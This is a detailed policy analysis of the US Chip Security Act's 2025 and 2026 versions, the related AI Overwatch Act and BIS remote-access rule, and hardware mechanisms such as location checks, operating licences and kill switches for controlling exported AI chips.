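The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips have some way of detecting diversion. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on May 8, 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, have led the effort in the House. In 2026 supporters began trying to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

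As of December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill for fiscal 2027. The reporter Maggie Eastland wrote, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that they had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills after minimal changes. The best guide to the Act's contents is therefore an amendment that Huizenga drafted for the defence bill, dated June 28, 2026 and published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Even minimal changes could matter, because in several clauses the choice between "may" and "shall" determines whether the Commerce Secretary is required to act.

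### From 180 days to a year

Cotton's bill would have required, within 180 days, that every covered chip have a mechanism to verify its location before it could be exported. The June 2026 amendment gives the Secretary more time and many more choices.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | An approved way to detect illegal diversion to a country of concern |
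| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Products | Advanced chips and computers in the listed export classes | Similar classes, but only data-centre products |
| Reports of possible diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Optional, if the final rule includes them |
| Government record of locations and users | Optional | Optional, with wider powers to demand information |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if the Secretary finds them appropriate | Optional |
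| Waiver | None | Available if the rules harm US competitiveness and two other tests are met |

If the president signed the amendment into law on January 1, 2027, the Secretary would have to start studying possible mechanisms that day. A report to Congress would be due within 210 days, by July 30, and proposed rules within 270 days, by September 28. The final rule and the requirement itself would have to be in place by January 1, 2028. That would leave about three months to collect public comments on the proposed rules, answer them and write the final rule.

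The longer deadline of one year appeared before the 2026 amendment, in an August 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025). The draft also required a chip to be "secured by" a security mechanism, whereas Cotton's bill had specified location verification.

Both the 2025 bill and the 2026 amendment limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Commerce therefore could not begin by requiring a method that nobody had developed. The amendment also requires the rule to be consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's own report, so cautious recommendations would lead to a weak rule.

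### What counts as a check

The June 2026 amendment lets Commerce accept any of these:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic company certifications that all the chips are accounted for
- timed challenges from a landmark server
- any other method, or mix of methods, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a country of concern

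To use the certification option, a firm must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of such a firm, or persuade the Secretary that it is reliable. Commerce must also find that the American firm or its subsidiaries keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia could plausibly qualify, but a Malaysian reseller that gives up control of its servers when it ships them to customers could not.

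Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and parties, and the amendment cites national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion as grounds for doing so. For example, Commerce could accept certifications from that American cloud company but require a Malaysian-owned data centre next door to answer daily pings. This would let Commerce concentrate its effort where smuggling is most likely, but it could also give American companies lighter requirements than their foreign competitors in the same country.

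The mechanism would only have to reveal whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that the Secretary adds. If a buyer moved its chips from Malaysia to Indonesia without permission, the mechanism would not have to detect the move unless the Secretary had added Indonesia to the list. Delay-based verification suits this narrower aim because it can often rule out China, though it cannot identify a building. The mechanism would do little about chips that BIS has licensed for sale to China, because those chips are already in a destination of concern legally, so the Act would mainly police chips exported to third countries.

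The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, sends it on to another foreign country, or transfers it within a foreign country. It therefore seems not to cover a chip that is already in a Singapore data centre and stays with the same owner, but it would apply if the owner sold the chip to another Singapore company.

Commerce's proposed rules would have to explain how the checks would work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad, and allow some flexibility. Breaking any of the rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and carry the same penalties.

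### Reports and the government's record

The 2025 bill would have required anyone licensed or otherwise authorized to export a covered chip to tell BIS promptly about credible information that the chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. The June 2026 amendment provides only that the final rule "may" include a reporting requirement.

If Commerce did include one, however, it could be more demanding, because it would apply whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a country of concern. A smuggled chip that stopped responding would meet that test even if nobody had credible information about where it was. A chip switched off for repairs would also meet it, which is why the amendment allows a reasonable time to check or fix the mechanism before reporting. If that grace period were short, BIS could receive hundreds of harmless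 reports a day from a large operator, but a longer one would give smugglers more time to act before anyone told BIS.

The Secretary could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Both versions of the bill make this record optional, although missing replies would mean little without it. Cotton's bill required only holders of licences and other authorizations to supply information if the Secretary asks. The amendment extends this duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips, which could include warehouse operators.

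The Secretary could verify the location and ownership of chips that *have been* exported. On a natural reading, this would include chips sold before the Act, even those not required to carry a mechanism.

### Kill switches, geofencing and hardware changes

Cotton's bill would have required Commerce to study much stronger controls within a year, including workload verification (checking what a chip is computing) and changing how illicitly acquired chips work. If Commerce found additional mechanisms appropriate, it would have had to require them within two more years.

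Huizenga's June 2026 amendment drops both of these from the list of things to study. Commerce would first assess possible enhancements after two years, repeat the assessment annually for three years, and decide whether to require any. The assessment would still have to cover any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, which could include the two that were dropped.

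The amendment also contains six rules of construction, which are instructions on how to interpret the Act. They all begin "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", and the first two deal with controls that buyers and manufacturers have particular reason to fear:

- The first covers mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality. Its examples are a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity.
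- The second covers location verification that would require physical changes to hardware.

Under this wording, the Act cannot be read as ordering the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring one. A Secretary who decided in 2029 that kill switches were an appropriate enhancement could argue that the Act left the choice open, and could point to another of the six rules, which preserves the department's enforcement powers under existing law. By contrast, the AI Overwatch Act, a companion bill, contains an explicit prohibition, stating that BIS "may not issue a general license".

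A company that challenged the kill switch could point out that Congress had specifically said it was not asking for one, and that the sponsors had removed the study of ways to alter illicitly acquired chips. A court might conclude that Congress had not meant to give the Secretary that power under this Act. The rule is therefore good evidence of what the sponsors want now, but it guarantees little about what a later Secretary might do.

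The wording on hardware has another gap because it mentions only location verification. It does not cover physical changes for other purposes, such as making a chip harder to tamper with, and the amendment's definition of a security mechanism expressly includes hardware.

The exemption for chips inside the United States is firmer, although it appears in the same list. The main requirement covers only chips exported or transferred abroad, so a chip that stays in the country would be exempt even without the rule of construction. The exclusion of chips that are not for data centres is similarly firm because it is also part of the definition of a covered product.

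### "Increased flexibility in export controls"

The idea that better checks could lead to more sales has been in the bill from the beginning. Cotton's version included a finding that security mechanisms may help detect smuggling, "thereby allowing for increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, more streamlined shipments to more international partners. The finding was in a "sense of Congress" section, which expresses an opinion and creates no duty. The August 2025 draft kept it, but the June 2026 amendment has no such section.

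In the 210-day report, the Secretary must still give Congress "any recommendations" for changing export controls to allow more flexibility about which countries can receive chips with security mechanisms. The 2025 bill also called for such recommendations, but not until two years after enactment.

The finding and the duty to report do not require anyone to relax a control. The Secretary could report having no recommendations. If the Secretary recommended that Malaysian buyers with verified chips no longer need licences, the change would take effect only if BIS amended its rules, and Congress would not have to respond. The amendment contains no relaxation rule, meaning a rule that sets in advance what lighter conditions or larger sales would follow from proven compliance.

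The timing also makes an early relaxation less likely. The first recommendations are due about five months before the final rule, so Commerce would have no record of how buyers behaved under the new checks. Later reports could use such a record, but they are required to consider flexibility only for chips with *enhanced* mechanisms, though the Secretary could choose to recommend more. A Malaysian company that had passed every basic check for two years might therefore find that the next report discussed easier access only for buyers who accepted stronger controls.

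### Can the industry do it?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, calls the indictment in the Super Micro case a week earlier the decisive trigger. Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, also cited the case. He argued that China's AI capabilities still rely heavily on American technology and illicit purchases, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

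Supporters have tended to describe the bill as stricter than it is. Moolenaar's committee presented it as requiring location verification. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs it, said in December that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". ZDNet Korea's description is closer to the June text. It called the committee's version light regulation that recognized some of companies' existing security practices and did not force them to add location tracking or remote shutdown.

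The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

Foster gave a very different account in an interview with MIT Technology Review in November. He said Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical questions had told him the company could implement the safeguards, and he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because he is a sponsor of the bill and was recalling private conversations.

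Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. When it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign cloud companies, it said that the software verifies where each chip is, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). Nvidia can hardly argue that location checks are infeasible for these customers when it requires them.

The industry's objection was stronger against Cotton's bill, which would have required location verification on every covered chip within six months. Under the June 2026 amendment, Commerce could use inspections if pings did not work for some chips. The sponsors have also required Commerce to analyse the costs, consult the industry, and recommend technically feasible, cost-effective mechanisms.

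The Act could be hard to administer even if it is technically feasible. Nvidia's requirement may not apply to small companies that buy servers from resellers. Inspections could cover these buyers, but BIS has very few inspectors in Asia and the amendment would not fund more. If Commerce relied heavily on inspections and company certifications, exporters could comply with the Act without Commerce learning much more about the buyers most likely to smuggle.

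Huizenga's reply to the industry was more about whether the law was needed than whether it was feasible. According to ZDNet Korea, he said that some companies claimed not to know about smuggling, but that the problem of diversion remained unsolved. His reply has some force because Nvidia denied for most of this period that diversion was happening, but it does not show which mechanism would work.

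### Would the checks make chips less secure?

The cybersecurity objection is that any function letting an outsider query a chip gives hackers something new to attack. A flaw in it could affect many data centres at once, because they would all run the same software. A central record of where the chips are and who uses them would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

The danger depends on what the function can do. A simple delay-based check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing or let the verifier stop it, although a badly written update could still introduce a flaw. A kill switch is much more dangerous because an attacker who gained control of it could shut down the chips.

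Supporters can point to several protections in the June 2026 amendment. Besides the rule of construction on cybersecurity, the amendment requires Commerce to consult security experts and align the mechanisms with best practices in security and privacy. When Commerce considers later enhancements, it must analyse whether they could introduce new vulnerabilities, and it must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. Under Cotton's bill, Commerce would do a similar analysis but prioritize only confidentiality.

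These protections are strongest for the later mechanisms. The initial study must include a cost analysis, but the amendment does not explicitly require an analysis of new vulnerabilities until the assessment two years after enactment. By then, the first mechanisms could have been running for a year. Commerce could close this gap by analyzing vulnerabilities before it writes the first rule.

### The competitiveness waiver

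Chip companies also worry that foreign buyers will choose rival products that do not report their location. The June 2026 amendment would have Commerce compare foreign chips with American ones every year and would let the Secretary waive any of the Act's requirements. To do so, the Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and find all of the following:

1. The mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness.
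2. They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
3. Enough foreign chips are available without such mechanisms to cause problems that existing export control powers have not adequately addressed.

Suppose Malaysian data centres began buying large numbers of Chinese chips because those chips had no location checks. To grant a waiver, the Secretary would need to show not only that American chips were losing sales, but also that keeping the checks was bad for national security and that the department's other powers had not solved the problem. The Secretary would then have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver began, but would not need its approval. A waiver could lighten buyers' duties, but the Secretary could grant one only because American chips were losing sales to competitors, not because buyers had behaved well.

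### The AI Overwatch Act

Congressional leaders packaged the Chip Security Act with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar all sales of the strongest AI chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, including conditional sales in which the buyer offers assurances. The Match Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on April 30, with Warren among his co-sponsors. It would require BIS to deny every licence for a "restricted" chip bound for China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. One test for a restricted chip is a total processing performance of at least 21,000. The H100 is below this threshold, at about 15,800, and Blackwell chips are above it. For chips first marketed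 after January 1, 2026, the threshold is 4,800.

The April bill set no end date for this ban. In the Senate's defence bill, the ban lasts 18 months, down from two years, according to a press report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks republished as *Tech* (2026).

Weaker AI chips could still go to China under licence, but on difficult terms. Under the April bill, BIS would have to send Congress the application and the proposed conditions at least 30 days before approving a sale. It would also have to certify that there were "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer had not supported, and would not support, a country of concern's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities. A location check could not establish that, because it does not show how a chip is used. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists somewhat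 different certifications for the July version, including one that the export would not help unauthorized parties to use the chips remotely.

The April bill contains a definite relaxation for American companies. A "trusted United States person" could send covered chips to most countries without the licence required by the main AI chip rules, as long as it or a subsidiary kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, screen its customers, pass annual checks and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. BIS would only have to "consider options" for extending the exemption to allied countries. Banks did not include the exemption in his July list of key provisions.

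If both Acts became law on January 1, 2027, and the ban ran from that date, the ban would end in July 2028. By then, the requirement for chips to carry security mechanisms would have been in force for only about six months, so Commerce would have little evidence from the new checks when it could again consider licences for Blackwell chips. Neither bill would require it to approve any.

The Overwatch Act has faced more political difficulty. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve a version by its chairman, Brian Mast, that would have let Congress block individual licences by joint resolution. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and shared a post that called it a constraint on the president.

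### The route through Congress

Senators put all three bills into their version of the defence bill in July, but Democrats blocked debate on it because of the Iran war and its overall cost. The vote to begin debate was 50–46, short of the 60 needed, and the House passed its own version 219–206 eight days later, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The scandal over Huang and Megaspeed led lawmakers to renew the push in November. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had worked with lawmakers on the measures but had not endorsed them.

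Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three bills the last approval they needed on December 3, shortly before Huang testified to the committee. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it, so late changes were possible. Eastland notes that a year earlier Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a measure from the defence bill that would have given American companies priority access to AI chips.

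## Checks and controls beyond location

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it or for what. A customer in Beijing can send work to that chip over the internet almost as easily as a customer in Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which the Indian news agency IANS describes as verifying chips' identity and location, has the same limitation. To enforce a rule about users or uses, BIS needs to know who the data centre's customers are and what they run.

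### The remote-access rule

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that BIS's 2023 headquarters test covered exports "for an entity" based in China or Macau, but did not say whether this included chips that a Chinese company only rented. BIS's general advice on cloud computing suggested it did not. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them instead, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of AI chips.

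The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, regulates this renting. A supplier now needs an export licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

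The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Suppose a data centre in Osaka has 4,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese company, which is below the threshold. If it rented out 800, anyone who knowingly supplied the data centre with more chips would need a licence.

The rule also applies to chips after delivery. If the Osaka company started with only Japanese customers and later rented 800 chips to the Chinese company, it would need a licence for the change. It would need one even if it had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn buyers about this, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or "face future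 export restrictions".

The word "for" extends the rule to some indirect customers. The Osaka company might rent its chips to a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this can also require a licence if the supplier has reason to know. Suppliers must now find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew. This gives suppliers a reason to ask questions they previously had an incentive to avoid.

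BIS exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts to users, because it does not see the same threat in them. To use this exemption, a data centre must know what its customer's software does and submit an online report. The same chips could also be used to train a language model, and a location check would not detect the change.

A customer can stay under the threshold in at least two ways. BIS adds up capacity across data centres if they are linked and work as a single pooled resource, but a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators would apparently stay below the limit at all of them. The threshold also measures speed, not total work, so a customer could do a fair amount of training over a long period without anybody needing a licence. For example, 750 H100s running for a year at 40 percent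 of their peak speed would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the 10²⁶ at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run.

The legal basis of the rule may also be open to challenge. BIS now says its 2023 rule always covered some rentals, including those that gave a Chinese company remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has advised companies that read the old rule more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster call such claims about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale point out that BIS earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department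 and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale see as a sign of disagreement within the government. Data-centre companies that relied on the old advice have good reason to question how long the new advice will last.

### Checking customers and what they rent

The table lists the main controls beyond location, in increasing order of the power they give the seller and its government over a delivered chip.

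| Control | What it uses | Result | Readiness | If it wrongly fails an honest owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer check | Ownership records, declared use | Approval or a warning sign | In use | The sale is late or lost |
| Provisioning audit | A cloud company's customer and capacity records | Capacity given to each customer | Untried in export control, but possible within about a year | An investigation |
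| Workload report | Measurements signed by the chip | Amount or type of computing | Some parts exist | An investigation |
| Linking limit | Chip identities and a permitted number | Fast connections work or do not | Design stage | Chips cannot work together |
| Operating licence | Signed permission and a meter | The chip runs or stops | Design stage | A working chip stops |
| Remote disabling | A signed command | The chip stops | Proposal | Many chips could stop at once |

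Avellar and Grunewald describe exporters' existing customer checks as mostly collecting documents to confirm that the buyer is not a front for a restricted company. They propose that exporters also use specialised software to search corporate filings for hidden owners and for links to companies on BIS's restricted lists, which they rate as moderately effective. They also suggest comparing the buyer's stated purpose with its business, which would expose a furniture shop that ordered 2,000 H100s. They rate the effectiveness of this comparison as low, probably because a smuggler can register a company with a more plausible business.

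A customer check happens before the sale and cannot show what the buyer does later. An independent audit of the checks can confirm that the exporter did them properly, but it has the same limit. A provisioning audit covers the period after delivery by examining how much computing capacity a cloud company has given each customer. In the Osaka example, the auditor would add up the chips rented to Chinese-owned customers and see whether the total was nearer 700 or 800. BIS needs this information to enforce the remote-access rule. However, the records come from the company under audit, which could leave out a customer, and honest customers may not want outsiders to know how much computing power they buy.

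If a customer fails these checks, the seller can refuse further sales. According to The Korea Times, Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after it blocked some inspections. That could prevent future shipments, but it gave Nvidia no control over the GPUs Megaspeed already had.

### Reports on what a chip computes

A chip could also measure its own work and report on it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work, drawing on a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

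In the simplest version, a meter in the chip counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity. The meter would ideally run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the chip's owner cannot read or alter. The chip then signs the total, just as it signs its reply in a location check. The signed total might show that a customer's job took 3 × 10²⁴ operations without revealing the model or its data.

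Working out what type of job the chip was doing is harder. Training a leading model requires many chips, running steadily near their top speed and exchanging data in characteristic patterns, so developers could train software to recognise it. A customer could disguise the pattern by adding irrelevant calculations, or divide the job among several cloud companies so that none of them saw all of it. The software would also raise false alarms, because a retailer training a large recommendation model could look much like a company training a language model, though only the retailer would qualify for BIS's exemption. If a false alarm led only to a question from an auditor, the retailer could explain what it was doing.

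More detailed reports could show that a developer avoided a certain dataset or carried out a safety test. The H100 has dedicated hardware to encrypt data passing between a single GPU and the rest of the computer. But O'Gara and colleagues list large-scale verification across many GPUs as an open research question.

Even a perfect report covers only the chips that signed it. A company could submit accurate reports from 500 chips and leave out another 500 working on the same job. The verifier therefore needs to know which chips were connected to each other.

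### RAND's two designs

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues published a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, on technical features that could exempt chips from the controls in classes 3A090 and 4A090. The features were meant to make chips above the performance thresholds much harder to misuse, so that the US could allow their sale. Kulp and colleagues described two designs, the fixed set and offline licensing.

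A fixed set is a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. The manufacturer assembles the group and configures each chip to recognize the others. A university could use its set for research, but it could not combine fifty sets into an efficient supercomputer. The chips would stop working if they detected that someone had changed their firmware or added an unauthorized chip.

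O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, in which each chip proves its identity to the others before they exchange data and communicates with only a limited number of them. A regulator or other trusted authority can raise or lower this limit. To enforce it, the chips could encrypt everything they send each other, so that chips without the right keys could not exchange anything useful. The H100 lacks this encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia advertises it for Blackwell, so some of the necessary hardware now exists, although Nvidia sells it to protect customers' data, not to limit how many chips they can connect.

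There are several ways round a linking limit:

- The owner could send data through the ordinary processors in the servers, which is slower.
- Separate sets could each train a copy of the model on different data and exchange only averaged updates. The owner might need to break into just a few chips to pass these updates between sets.
- Better methods of training across distant data centres would reduce the need for fast connections in the first place.

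The limit could also cause problems for honest owners. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a fixed set of 256 chips would need about one new chip a year. If the set rejected the replacement, it would shrink, and if it flagged the replacement as tampering, all 256 chips might stop. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an unsolved problem.

RAND's other design, offline licensing, would make the chip depend on an operating licence. The licence is a short file, signed by a licensing authority, that permits a particular chip to do a certain amount of work. It would work roughly like this:

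1. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. The chip does not need an internet connection, so the owner could bring the file on a memory stick.
2. The chip checks the signature and starts running.
3. A meter measures the work, and a counter that can only go up prevents the owner from using an old licence again.
4. When the chip has used up its allowance, it stops until it gets another licence.

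A licence for 720 hours of full-speed work would last 30 days if the chip ran constantly, or 60 days at half load. The authority could refuse to renew it until the chip passed a location check. A smuggled chip would work only until its allowance ran out, which would make it worth much less to a buyer in China.

A licensing error would be much more serious than a reporting error because the chip would stop. If a data centre were training a model on 10,000 chips and each chip's monthly licence renewal had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, at least one chip would stop in about 10 percent of months. The chips constantly exchange results, so the whole job would pause until somebody replaced the stopped chip. Early renewal and spare chips would help with such accidents, but not if the authority stopped issuing licences because of a cyberattack or a trade dispute.

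O'Gara and colleagues discuss offline licensing as a future option for governments if the risks justify it or buyers are less trusted. Avellar and Grunewald's list of methods that BIS could adopt within about a year includes neither linking limits nor operating licences. Since 2024, companies have built more of the reporting system than of either RAND design, first with the H100 location prototype and then with Fleet Intelligence. It is therefore too early to exempt chips from controls on the basis of these designs. O'Gara and colleagues think governments would need extremely high confidence to roll back existing controls. They consider it more feasible to use reliable mechanisms to keep the controls from spreading to more third countries.

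### Remote disabling

With remote disabling, the chip runs until it receives a signed command to stop. This would work less well against smugglers than an operating licence, because they could disconnect the chip so that the command never arrived, whereas a chip that needs a licence stops if it doesn't receive one. Remote disabling would work best on the connected chips of an honest data centre, where it is least needed.

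Another version, geolocking, would have the chip determine its own location and restrict itself in a prohibited country. Errors in the location check could then shut down legitimate chips. In the earlier example, where 1 percent of 100,000 chips failed the check each day for innocent reasons, about 1,000 would shut down daily unless the system allowed time for another attempt.

Anyone who stole the key for signing shutdown commands could stop every chip that accepted commands signed with it. A thief with a licensing key could instead issue licences to smuggled chips, but could not directly stop a chip that already had a valid licence.

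### Foster's plan for an operating licence

In May 2025, Congressman Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, announced plans for a bill with two parts. One would have US regulators write rules for tracking chips to confirm that they were where their export licences allowed. The other would prevent chips from starting up without authorization, so a chip would have to check for an operating licence each time it was switched on.

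The Chip Security Act, which Foster later sponsored, requires a way to detect diversion but not a start-up check. He acknowledged that the start-up check would be technically harder. The manufacturer would have to decide how a chip recognises a valid licence and what happens to a data centre that cannot get one after a power cut. A smuggler could also avoid a check that happens only at start-up by keeping the chip running. RAND's meter would address this because a running chip would use up its allowance even if it never restarted.

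### Rules that several parties must approve

An operating licence gives a lot of power to whoever issues it. In 2024, James Petrie and colleagues proposed a way to share that power, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and check that each job followed certain rules. Outsiders could examine the processor's design. The owners or governments concerned could later change the rules only if enough of them approved.

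It matters whose approval is needed to change a chip's rules. Suppose the US government, Nvidia and the Malaysian government each hold a key, and any two can approve a change. The two American parties could then impose a new limit over Malaysia's objection. If all three had to agree, Malaysia could block the limit, but any one of them could also block an urgent security fix. Malaysia might reasonably accept different voting rules for security fixes and for new restrictions.

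Shared approval also does not prove that the chip has no backdoor. Malaysia would need to check that the manufacturer had built the processor to the published design, which is difficult when one company designs the chip and another makes it overseas. If this check were possible, the proposal would make Washington's control less one-sided. At present it is a research design that data centres cannot buy.

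### Is detection enough?

Supporters of stronger controls argue that detection without enforcement recovers nothing, which is true of the chips themselves. Location checks would not have stopped the 2,400 H100s that went through Malaysia from working in China, whereas an operating licence would have made them unusable after some weeks or months.

Detection could still reduce future smuggling. BIS could see which company last had the chips, stop further sales to it and investigate the people behind it. Avellar and Grunewald argue for combining detection with enforcement, since their methods detect violations but do not enforce compliance by themselves. This approach would work well against a large cloud company that wants to buy every new generation of chips, but much less well against a shell company that has to make only one sale. The case for locks is therefore strongest for small or new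 buyers.

### Could a location check become a lock?

Critics worry that building a reporting function into chips will make it easier to add a lock that blocks their use. Chinese authorities have gone further and accused Nvidia of building hidden access into its chips.

Location checks and locks both need a secret key, protected firmware and a way to communicate with an outside authority. O'Gara and colleagues note that some hardware-enabled mechanisms might need only a software update, and that location reports could be combined with geolocking. But a lock has to withstand an owner who is trying to break it, possibly with a government's help, while a location check can rely on the cooperation of an owner who wants to prove that its chips are in the right place. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering as an open challenge.

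A weak lock could also give the seller real power over honest buyers but little over smugglers. A smuggler might remove the lock, but a legitimate data centre would be reluctant to tamper with chips that it needs Nvidia to repair.

Much of that power would come from firmware updates, which exist whether or not a chip reports its location. A manufacturer that can sign firmware could put a restriction in an update, though an owner could refuse to install it. If a chip needed the latest firmware to pass its location check, the owner could no longer practically refuse. For a buyer worried about a lock, it therefore matters who controls updates and whether the buyer can keep an older version.

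Critics can point out that Foster announced tracking and a start-up check together, that Cotton's bill would have required a study of changing how smuggled chips work, and that Nvidia made its voluntary monitoring software compulsory for many foreign customers within a year. But the sponsors later dropped that study and specified that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch. This suggests that some supporters want a lock but have not yet persuaded Congress to require one. Buyers who want a firmer guarantee against a lock would need a law that explicitly prohibits it, or a veto over changes to their chips.

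## How verification could turn a refused licence into an approved one

Location checks and customer audits would give BIS more information about chips after delivery, but officials would still have to decide whether to allow the sale. That information can turn a refusal into an approval only if it changes their view of the risks.

### A model of the licensing decision

Let B be the benefit to the United States of a sale, p the probability that the buyer diverts the chips, and L the harm if it does. The benefit includes the seller's revenue and any diplomatic gain. The harm is whatever the chips would add to the capabilities of China's armed forces and AI companies. A government that weighed only these things would license the sale when

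B > p × L

or, dividing both sides by L, when p is below B / L.

Suppose B = 1 and L = 10, so the threshold is 0.1. BIS would refuse a buyer with p = 0.15, because the expected harm of 1.5 is greater than the benefit. If verification cut p to 0.05, the expected harm would fall to 0.5 and BIS would approve the sale. The United States would gain 0.5 instead of nothing, so the checks would be worthwhile if they cost less than 0.5.

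Verification changes the decision only for buyers near the threshold, as these invented cases show:

| Buyer | p without checks | p with checks | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established cloud company | 0.06 | 0.02 | Approved either way |
| New data-centre operator | 0.15 | 0.05 | Refused without checks, approved with them |
| Suspected shell company | 0.60 | 0.40 | Refused either way |

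The new operator gets access it would not otherwise have had, while the established company gets the same chips as before with more duties. The established company could reasonably see the checks as only extra control by the seller.

### Deterrence without a lock

A location check that cannot disable a chip lowers p for the current shipment only by deterring the buyer from diverting it. Deterrence works only if the buyer expects that diversion will make it lose access to future chips, lead to fines or prison sentences for its managers, or bring exposure that drives away customers and lenders.

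Suppose a company could make an extra $30 million by sending its chips to China, and would lose $100 million in fines and future business if BIS found out. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, its expected loss is $10 million, so diversion pays. If location checks raise the chance to 50 percent, the expected loss is $50 million and diversion no longer pays. But a shell company set up for one order might have only $1 million to lose, so diversion would pay even if BIS were certain to find out. Its owners might still fear prison if they live somewhere the United States can have them arrested.

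The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a post from a think tank that supports the bill, describes delay-based checks as a strong deterrent, especially for large projects, because a smuggler would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. It also recommends a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their tips. Whistleblowers can report chips that are switched off and so cannot respond to a ping.

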